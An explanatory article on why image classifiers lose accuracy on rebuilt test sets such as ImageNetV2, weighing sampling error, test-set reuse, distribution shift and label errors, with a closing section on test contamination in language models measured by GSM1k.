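# Why Image Classifiers Lose Accuracy on New Test Sets: Biased Test Construction and Other Causes

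## The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 and the possible causes

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "goldfish" or "pier". Since 2010 researchers have measured progress at this task largely on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new photographs by the ImageNet procedure, as closely as they could reconstruct it, and tested existing classifiers on them. Every classifier was less accurate on the new photographs than on the originals, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. For the best classifier, the loss was about as large as the field's gains over the preceding five years. The new photographs, now known as ImageNetV2, were supposed to be no harder than the old ones. Researchers still don't fully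 know why accuracy fell, and the possible explanations have quite different implications for the classifiers.

### Test sets, accuracy and distributions

A classifier learns from a training set, a large number of photographs labeled with their class names. Its developers adjust the classifier until it reproduces those names. A program that had only stored the training photographs would also reproduce the names but might fail on new photographs, so developers set aside a separate collection, the test set, and measure how often the finished classifier is right on it.

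Accuracy is commonly measured in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-ranked classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the yearly ImageNet competition, explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they allowed five guesses because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. They give the example of a picture labeled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. The classifier cannot determine which fruit the label names, but its five guesses can include both.

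A test score is useful as an estimate of how well the classifier would do on new photographs. Statisticians treat the test set as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited supply of labelled photographs, some kinds more common than others, and call this supply the data distribution. In practice, the distribution behind ImageNet is whatever the collection procedure would produce if it ran forever. Nobody can write it down, but it depends on the website, the search terms, the years, the people who checked the images and the rules they followed. A change in any of these is called a distribution shift.

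If two test sets come from the same distribution and a classifier doesn't depend on either, its accuracy on both should agree up to sampling error. Sampling error is the random difference between a finite test set and the whole distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) stated this expectation in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* before first testing it. Nearly every published comparison of classifiers relies on it.

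### The construction of ImageNet

The ImageNet project aimed to collect human-verified photographs for most English nouns. Its classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms and arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The ImageNet competition used 1,000 of the roughly 22,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. From 2012 on, its data consisted of about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

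Most researchers report their results on the validation images because the labels are public, so the validation set has in practice become the test set. It is the original test set in any comparison with ImageNetV2. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

The organisers searched for candidate photographs by entering each class's WordNet synonyms into image search engines. They added a word from the parent class to some queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The training images came from several search engines, but the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

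Search results contain many irrelevant pictures, so the organisers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of the class and marked those that contained the object. Several workers judged each image independently, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority had marked it. The required majority depended on the class. Russakovsky and colleagues note, for example, that it takes more votes to be sure an image shows a Burmese cat than to be sure it shows a cat. At least ten workers voted on a first sample of images from each class, and an algorithm used those votes to set the level of agreement needed for the remaining images.

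The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one class at a time. Nobody asked them what else was in the picture, or whether another of the 1,000 classes fitted better. The organisers checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of the labels they checked were correct.

### The construction of ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues tried to replicate the ImageNet validation set because it has a single main source and public labels, and has long been used to develop models. As in the original, they took candidate images from Flickr and used the WordNet synonyms as search terms.

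The ImageNetV2 team searched for photographs taken and uploaded in the year from 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of the 2012 competition data, and added a second year for classes that ran short. Photographs from ImageNet's own collection years would have been the closest match in time, but the ImageNet team might already have taken most of the good ones, and near-duplicates of old images could have slipped in. The ImageNetV2 team sorted the results by upload date instead of Flickr's "relevance" ranking, because that ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models already recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

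The workers' task closely followed the original. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the class definition and selected the ones that belonged, and at least ten workers judged every image. Each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how often their workers accepted the old images. The share of workers who accepted an image is called its selection frequency. They chose ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies were distributed much as in the original set. They also assembled two easier versions from images with higher selection frequencies, but "ImageNetV2" usually refers to the matched version, MatchedFrequency.

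Finally, they reviewed every image by hand, replacing wrong images and near-duplicates, until the set stopped changing after 33 rounds. In one round they noticed that about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues. The original set had fewer of these, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. They finished the review before running any classifier on the new images. Even so, the shark decision was a judgement, and copying a test set this way requires many of them.

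The same group had already made a smaller new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10's makers had picked their images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under search keywords. Plenty of unused thumbnails remained under the same keywords, so the group could match the original test set more closely than it could for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues identified the 25 most common keywords in each class and matched their proportions. These proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of civilian airliners would have looked quite different. One author selected images, as students had done for the original, and another checked the selections, as the original researchers had done. The final set had about 2,000 images. The 2018 study tested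 about 30 classifiers on it, and the 2019 study added more classifiers and revised the figures.

### The results

Recht and colleagues evaluated classifiers from about a decade of research, from methods that predate deep neural networks to the best models of 2018. A selection of the top-1 results:

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
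|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
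| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |

The usual summary is that accuracy drops by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, although a few of the best ImageNet models lost slightly less than 11.

The comparison with five years of progress rests on top-5 accuracy, which fell from 96% to 90% for the best ImageNet model. The winners of the 2013 and 2014 competitions had reached 89% and 93%, so a state-of-the-art classifier of 2018 scored about as well on the new pictures as a 2013 classifier had on the old ones. The comparison conveys the size of the drop, but it does not mean that classifiers failed to improve in those five years, because the 2013 classifier would presumably have lost accuracy on the new pictures too.

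The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them to begin with. When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its original accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line on both benchmarks. In percent, the fitted lines are:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

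CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are greater than 1 (the 95% confidence intervals are 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet and 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10), so each point gained on the original test set comes with more than a point gained on the new one. On the ImageNet line, a model with 70% original accuracy should score 57.5% on the new set, a drop of 12.5 points, and a model with 80% should score 68.6%, a drop of 11.4. The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the predicted drop falls from 10.6 points at 90% original accuracy to about 7.2 at 95%.

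Better classifiers lose fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates can grow by a larger factor. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's roughly doubles.

### Dividing the drop into three terms

Recht and colleagues organise the possible causes with a short piece of algebra. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution behind it. Let S′ be the new test set and D′ the distribution behind that. Write L for the error rate of one fixed classifier, so that L(S) is the share of images in S that it gets wrong and L(D) is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution. Then:

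L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The equation always holds because L(D) and L(D′) cancel. For PNASNet, the left side is 17.1 − 27.8 = −10.7. The accuracy drop is the left side with its sign reversed, so a negative term on the right adds to the drop.

*The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D).* Suppose a group trains a hundred variants of a classifier and publishes the one with the fewest errors on S. Part of that variant's advantage may be luck with these particular images, in which case its error on S will be lower than its error over the whole distribution. When a research community repeats this for years on one test set, the published scores may rise without any matching improvement on other images. This is adaptive overfitting, which a new test set would reveal.

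The *distribution gap*, L(D) − L(D′), is the difference between the classifier's error on two unlimited supplies of images, so chance in drawing a test set does not affect it. It is nonzero only if the new procedure produces images or labels on which this classifier does better or worse.

The sampling term, L(D′) − L(S′), covers the possibility that the 10,000 new images may happen to be harder than is typical of their own distribution. Recht and colleagues call this the generalization gap. Nobody had chosen a classifier by its results on S′, so only chance can produce this gap, and with 10,000 images chance shifts accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction.

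Only L(S) and L(S′) are observable, so a drop of 10.7 points for a single classifier could come entirely from the adaptivity gap, entirely from the distribution gap, or from any mixture of the two. A clean test would need a second batch of images from the original collection, set aside at random and hidden for several years. D′ would then equal D, and the distribution gap would be zero. Recht and colleagues knew of no such batch for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so they compared the drops across many classifiers. They attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap, mainly because later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones despite more years of tuning on the test set.

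### Three meanings of "systematic bias"

If the distribution gap caused the drop, it is natural to blame systematic bias. "Systematic bias" can mean at least three things here, and they are easy to confuse.

In the widest sense, bias covers any non-random difference between the two test sets. Recht and colleagues point out that a collection procedure might pick difficult images more often than the original procedure did, and that this would be part of the distribution gap rather than chance. The later upload dates are also a difference of this kind, though they were deliberate and documented rather than a mistake. Blaming the drop on bias in this sense only means that neither luck nor overfitting explains it.

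In a narrower sense, biased construction means an unintended error in assembling the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that ImageNetV2 contains such an error. The makers of ImageNetV2 meant the new images to have the same selection frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where the new patients must have the same spread of ages as the old group for the results to be comparable. If the age records are unreliable, the recorded ages can match while the actual ages differ. Selection frequencies based on about ten workers per image are unreliable in the same way. After taking new measurements and applying a correction, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an average 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

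The third sense is a fault in the labels. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 original validation images and concluded that about 12% have a wrong label, 33.3% show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a near-identical American species. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A classifier that correctly answers "sidewinder" for this image is marked wrong.

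The 12% is far higher than the five errors in 1,500 (about 0.3%) that the ImageNet organisers had counted. The two checks covered different images and probably applied different standards, since Volkov and colleagues studied and revised the class definitions before they judged any labels.

Faulty labels can contribute to the accuracy drop only if they are more common in the new test set or reduce accuracy more there. If their frequency and effect were the same in both sets, they would lower both scores equally. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that images with several valid labels are more common in ImageNetV2, and that this accounts for a substantial part of the drop.

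The three-term equation does not separate these meanings. Its distributions cover both images and their labels, so a later upload date, a matching error and an excess of doubtful labels all contribute to the distribution gap. These causes can also overlap. Images with doubtful labels tend to have low selection frequencies, so correcting for selection frequency may also remove some of the label problem. Because of this overlap, one cannot simply add up the shares that each study assigns to its own cause.

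### Why the cause matters

The practical consequences depend on what caused the drop. If adaptive overfitting caused most of it, published ImageNet scores would be inflated, and readers would have reason to doubt a decade of reported improvements. Researchers would need new test sets and a limit on how often they can be used.

To the extent that the drop comes from an error in assembling ImageNetV2, or from labels that mark correct answers as wrong, the classifiers are better than their new scores indicate. Closing this part of the gap requires improving the test rather than training a new model. The test needs more votes per image, a correction for the noise in those votes, and better labels.

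Recht and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the drop was a failure of the classifiers, which handled differences in the new photographs badly. They wrote that current classifiers do not generalise reliably "even in the benign environment of a carefully controlled reproducibility experiment", and they mentioned autonomous vehicles, content moderation and medicine as fields where this would matter. If they are right, a hospital or a car maker should expect losses at least as large, because it cannot match its images to the training data as closely as the makers of ImageNetV2 did. By the estimate of Engstrom and colleagues, however, this explanation could account for only about four of the twelve points lost.

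## Chance, repeated use of the test set, and leaked test items

If the original ImageNet scores were too high, accuracy would fall even on a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution. Scores can be too high because of luck, years of tuning on the same test images, or the presence of test images (or close copies of them) in the training data.

### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction p of all the images in a distribution, and someone tests it on n images drawn at random from that distribution. The measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of test sets drawn this way give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is half a percentage point for 10,000 images, so the 95% interval is about one point either way.

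PNASNet scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2, with a standard error of 0.45 points and a 95% confidence interval from 71.3% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues note that even at a confidence level of 99.99%, the interval for 10,000 images extends only about two points in each direction.

The original score also has a sampling error, but with 50,000 images it is only 0.17 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.45² + 0.17²), or about 0.48 points. PNASNet's drop of 10.7 points is about 22 times as large, which is too large to be due to chance. The new CIFAR-10 test set has only about 2,000 images, so its confidence intervals are wider (about 1.6 points either way at 85% accuracy). Even so, the smallest drop in the earlier table, 2.9 points, is about six standard errors.

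The argument against chance rests on the size of the drop in accuracy and the size of the test set, and results from one classifier are enough to support it. The drops in the other classifiers are not separate pieces of evidence, because Recht and colleagues tested them all on the same 10,000 images, and an unlucky draw of images would have lowered accuracy for all of them.

### How tuning on a test set inflates scores

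The formula for the standard error assumes that nobody chose the classifier based on its results on the test images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

When researchers publish the best result from many classifiers, luck can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of exactly 75% and make unrelated errors. On 50,000 test images, the best of them will score about half a point above 75% by chance.

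Half a point is not much for a hundred attempts, and further attempts add little. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give the general rule in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If researchers fix k classifiers before looking at the n test images, the largest error in any of the k scores is on the order of √(log(k)/n). For 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 images, that is about 1.2 points. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) also finds little cause for concern when an experimenter designs all the models before testing any of them.

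Research does not usually work like that. A team looks at its test scores, keeps what helped, and designs the next model accordingly, so each model depends on the test results of the ones before it. In this adaptive setting the error can grow as fast as √(k/n), as Mania and colleagues point out. With the same 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 images, that comes to about 14 points, which is more than the whole drop on ImageNetV2. (Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are rough.)

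The large error comes from selecting classifiers by their test scores and then combining them. For example, a researcher could generate many classifiers that guess at random, test each one, and keep those that happened to do better than chance. A majority vote among them adds up their small advantages on the test images, so the combined classifier scores well on the test set but no better than chance on any other images. No serious laboratory does this on purpose, but combining the models that scored best is common practice.

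### What the slope rules out

If adaptive overfitting caused the accuracy drop, the drop should have grown over time. Later classifiers came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so more of their gains should be specific to those images. Accuracy on the original test set would rise faster than accuracy on the new one, giving the linear trend a slope below 1 or, in an extreme case, a flat line. The effect should be clearer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because experiments on its small images take little compute and researchers have probably tuned on it more.

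The slopes are above 1 on both benchmarks. On ImageNet, PNASNet scored 26.4 points higher than AlexNet on the original images and 28.2 points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model scored 4.9 points higher than ResNet-110 on the original test set and 10.3 points higher on the new one.

Even tiny improvements on the original test set carried over to the new one. In Recht and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 study, Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, raised one network's accuracy on the original test set by only 0.12 points. That is twelve images out of 10,000, a gain a sceptic would attribute to chance. On the new test set, Cutout raised the same network's accuracy by about 1.5 points. A second network gained about 1 point from Cutout on the original test set and 2.2 on the new one.

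This is good evidence against the version of adaptive overfitting that people feared most, in which published progress is an illusion. It does not rule out that tuning inflated all scores by roughly the same amount, which Recht and colleagues concede is possible. Later models would then still be better than earlier ones and the slope would not fall, but the whole line would lie lower on the new test set.

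On CIFAR-10, the constant can hardly exceed 2.9 points, the amount the best model lost, unless the new images were actually easier for that model. On ImageNet, the drops are all of similar size, so the same argument gives a ceiling of about 10 points, which is too high to be useful. However, the oldest methods lost about as much as the newest, which counts against a constant that large. AlexNet lost 12.5 points, and Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks that Recht and colleagues programmed themselves, lost 11.0. It would be odd if a decade of tuning had inflated the latest networks' scores no more than it inflated the scores of these older methods.

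The slope is also a flawed measure of overfitting because it depends on the new images as well as the tuning. Harder images can steepen the line by themselves, which could hide some diminishing returns. Recht and colleagues also measured the slope before anyone had corrected for the matching bias. A slope above 1 makes strong adaptive overfitting unlikely, but it does not show that the adaptivity gap is zero.

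### Near-duplicates, retuning and cross-validation on CIFAR-10

Because models for CIFAR-10 are quick to train, Recht and colleagues could test several explanations directly.

While removing near-duplicates from their new test set, they noticed that the original test set contained images they would have removed. For each original test image, they inspected the ten most similar training images under each of two similarity measures. They counted a pair as near-duplicates if it showed the same object in the same pose, perhaps with a different zoom or colour. About 800 of the 10,000 test images, or 8%, had a near-duplicate in the training set, and most classifiers labelled 99% to 100% of these test images correctly.

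To see how much this inflated the scores, take a classifier with 93% original accuracy and suppose it gets every near-duplicate right. If its accuracy on the remaining images is a, then

0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00

and a is about 0.924. The near-duplicates were worth 0.6 points, while classifiers of this kind lost 8 to 9 points on the new test set.

By the same arithmetic, duplicates could account for PNASNet's entire fall on ImageNet, from 82.9% to 72.2%, only if about 38% of the original test images had a near-copy in the training set, which would be hard to overlook.

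Recht and colleagues next checked hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the network adjusts its weights. If developers had fitted these settings to quirks of the old test images, other settings might do better on the new ones. The researchers took a VGG network and searched over seven learning rates, five levels of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best combination raised accuracy on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%, a gain of half a point compared with a drop of about eight. This gain is, if anything, an overestimate of what retuning can recover, because they chose the combination by its results on the new test set.

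Cross-validation gives the most direct evidence on constant inflation. Recht and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five parts of 10,000. They trained a network on four parts plus the original test set, then tested it on the remaining part. They did this five times for each of three networks.

| Network | Original test set (%) | Five left-out parts (%) | New test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
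| VGG-15 | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

The left-out parts had never served as the benchmark's test set. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the official test images, accuracy on the left-out images should have been lower, but it was about the same or slightly higher. This evidence is imperfect because developers trained on these images while designing the networks and may have ended up with designs that suit them. Near-duplicates also remain, and they raise accuracy on every split. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with a hidden inflation of several points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also ran cross-validation on ImageNet, and report that none of their follow-up checks on either benchmark could explain the size of the drop.

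### Test data held back from the start

MNIST, an older benchmark, had a hidden second batch of test images by accident. Recht and colleagues knew of no such batch for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. MNIST is a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, assembled in 1994 from a larger collection of the American standards agency NIST. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow then. The other 50,000 were then lost, and for 25 years researchers published results on the same 10,000.

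In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the missing digits. NIST's collection still held the original digits, but the surviving two-paragraph description of how the MNIST team had cropped, shrunk and centred them left out many details. They wrote a first version of the procedure, matched its output to the known MNIST training images, examined the worst matches, and corrected the procedure until the two sets agreed almost pixel for pixel. They then applied it to the missing test digits.

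To check the reconstruction, they ran LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, on the official test images and on their own reconstructions of the same digits. It made 0.82% errors on the official images and 0.81% on the reconstructed ones, so the processing made no visible difference. On the 50,000 recovered digits the error rate was 1.08%. Other methods showed the same pattern:

| Classifier, trained on MNIST | Errors on the official 10,000 digits (%) | Errors on the 50,000 recovered digits (%) |
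|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best published ensemble tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Error rates rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The intervals around most pairs of figures overlap or nearly do, but the differences are all in the same direction. The ranking barely changed, although VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which were very close, swapped places.

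Mania and colleagues cite the study as finding no overfitting, while Yadav and Bottou themselves conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than feared. Some of the increase may not come from tuning. The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit by looking up the most similar training digits and has essentially one setting to tune, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5's. The official 10,000 digits are also not quite a random sample of the 60,000, because about half come from a consecutive run by only 48 Census Bureau employees, whose handwriting was unusually clean. Either way, 25 years of reuse had an effect of well under one point.

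Contests on the website Kaggle allow the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. Organisations post prediction problems there, and anyone may submit solutions. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both without knowing which items belong to which, and see only their public score until the deadline. Kaggle then releases the private scores, which determine the winner. If contestants overfit, they overfit to the public part. Because the split is random, there should be no distribution gap between the parts.

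Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by accuracy, and plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In all but one contest the points followed the diagonal, so gains on the public part carried over in full to the private part. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces with robots, whose organisers confirmed that their split had not been properly random.

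Overfitting might be confined to the leading entries, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions by public score. In two of the four contests with the most submissions, these entries still followed the diagonal. Their public scores were about one point too high in the third, an insurance contest, and about one point too low in the fourth, a speech recognition contest. The other contests included two more outliers. One had a public test set of just 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

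Finally, Roelofs and colleagues asked how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In many contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt. This pattern would be expected if tuning inflates scores, which suggests that some adaptive overfitting occurred. But some of these test sets contain hundreds of thousands of items, so even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The effects were typically smaller than one percentage point of accuracy.

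*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of such contests, describes this result as a deep surprise. The result may not hold for ImageNet, because a Kaggle contest lasts months and ImageNet has been in use for more than a decade. But the busiest of these contests drew over 35,000 submissions, and its public scores remained reliable.

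### Why so much tuning did so little harm

The worst-case formula allowed for 14 points of inflation, but researchers who looked for it found one point or less. This seems to be partly because classifiers resemble one another.

Mania and colleagues measured this on 66 ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues had collected. They counted two classifiers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Classifiers with these accuracies would agree on about 62% of images if their errors were independent, but they agreed on 85%. All 66 were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

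Similarity between classifiers matters because researchers overfit to a test set by selecting classifiers that scored well on it by chance. If two classifiers succeed and fail on nearly the same images, chance affects their scores almost equally, so testing the second adds little opportunity for a lucky score. Testing a thousand such classifiers therefore carries much less risk of overfitting than testing a thousand whose errors are unrelated.

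Ignoring similarity between classifiers, Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 classifiers of average accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. Accounting for the observed similarity raises the number about fourfold. If they also assume that some images are easy for every classifier and that errors on the others are independent, the number rises to around 100 million.

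These guarantees hold for classifiers fixed in advance. When researchers react to their scores, the calculation must also include every classifier they might have tried if the scores had been different. That number grows quickly, so even 100 million is not an excessive estimate. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity in an adaptive setting. They ran a program that searches automatically for good network designs on CIFAR-10, and 20 of the designs it evaluated, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, agreed on 97.5% of images. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%.

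Other explanations probably contribute. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt argued in 2015 that a test set lasts longer if researchers only take notice when a model beats the previous best, because most results then don't influence what anyone does next. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues argued in 2019 that having many classes also makes overfitting harder, and ImageNet has 1,000. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which looked at automated searches for good settings, cites their result as consistent with its own. In about 60% of those searches, it found no overtuning, which is when a search chooses settings that look better in validation but do worse on new data. The other 40% showed some overtuning, which occurs especially where data are scarce.

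Yadav and Bottou also argue that repeated use of a test set makes a single classifier's error rate unreliable much sooner than it makes comparisons between classifiers unreliable. Suppose that on 10,000 test images one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. Each error rate has an interval of roughly 0.3 percentage points either way, so the two intervals overlap. But both classifiers were tested on the same images, so only the images on which they differ matter for the comparison. If the first alone was wrong on 40 images and the second alone on 10, the second is clearly better. That conclusion would hold even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons on the same test set. After only 50 experiments, the interval for a single classifier's error rate, corrected for the repeated use, has already grown to half a point either way.

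A test set can therefore keep ranking classifiers correctly after its absolute scores have begun to drift. The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 is consistent with this, so it does not establish that the original scores were accurate. Similarity between models makes a large inflation unlikely, but it also makes any inflation about the same for every model, and the slope cannot detect uniform inflation. The evidence about such inflation on ImageNet is indirect and comes from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Kaggle, where the inflation was small.

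### When test items reach the training data

Tuning leaks information about a test set slowly, one score at a time. Leakage is much faster if the test items themselves are in the training data, because a model can then memorise the answers. Researchers call this contamination. The near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 are a mild case. The problem is more serious for language models, since developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are freely available.

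In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNetV2 study and rebuilt GSM8k, a popular test of this kind. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. A typical problem is to work out how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes letters of a given length to two friends twice a week. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models, producing a set of 1,205 called GSM1k.

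It is usually hard to show that a rebuilt test is no harder than the original. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many steps each GSM8k problem takes and asked their writers for new problems with the same proportions of step counts, giving them three GSM8k problems of similar difficulty as examples. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers differed. That removed about a third of the 2,108 new problems, and a quality audit removed a few more. Language models do worse with large numbers, so the team finally dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k as closely as possible.

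They then checked the match in several ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, and pure guessing would give 20%.
- Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They managed 4.07 on average from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.
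- Two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests.

The check with older models is especially useful because it separates the effect of leakage from that of difficulty. If the new problems were harder, models that could not have seen the old problems should also have done worse on the new ones. But both models are poor at arithmetic by later standards, so a modest difference in difficulty might not have shown up.

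The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. On a test of 1,205 problems, a model that solves 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way, so a small gap for one model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for patterns within families of models from the same developer. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored higher on GSM8k than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap, and some Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k, which suggests that their developers had been optimising for GSM8k.

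To test for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test problems. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the test problems also tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This means that a little over a third of the variation in the models' ranking by gap is associated with their ranking by probability. The result supports memorisation as a partial cause, but much of the variation could have other causes, such as training on material that resembles the test without copying it.

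Contaminated models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. A model without a gap may also have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models show no gap either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models reason well enough that having seen the answers makes no difference. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

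These gaps are uneven, whereas on ImageNetV2 every classifier lost accuracy and most lost a similar amount. This difference alone does not rule out leakage in ImageNet. Language-model developers each assemble their own training data, so leaks affect some model families and not others. Nearly all the classifiers in the ImageNet study learned from the same training set, so a leak in that set would have helped all of them. Better evidence against leakage in ImageNet comes from calculating how many near-duplicates it would take to explain the accuracy drop.

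Faulty scoring, by contrast, can make a model look worse than it is. The software that Zhang and colleagues used takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model mentions another number afterwards. They had people check some models' answers by hand and found no major change in the results. Still, a leaked test with faulty items or scoring can overstate and understate ability at the same time, and the final score does not show the size of either error.

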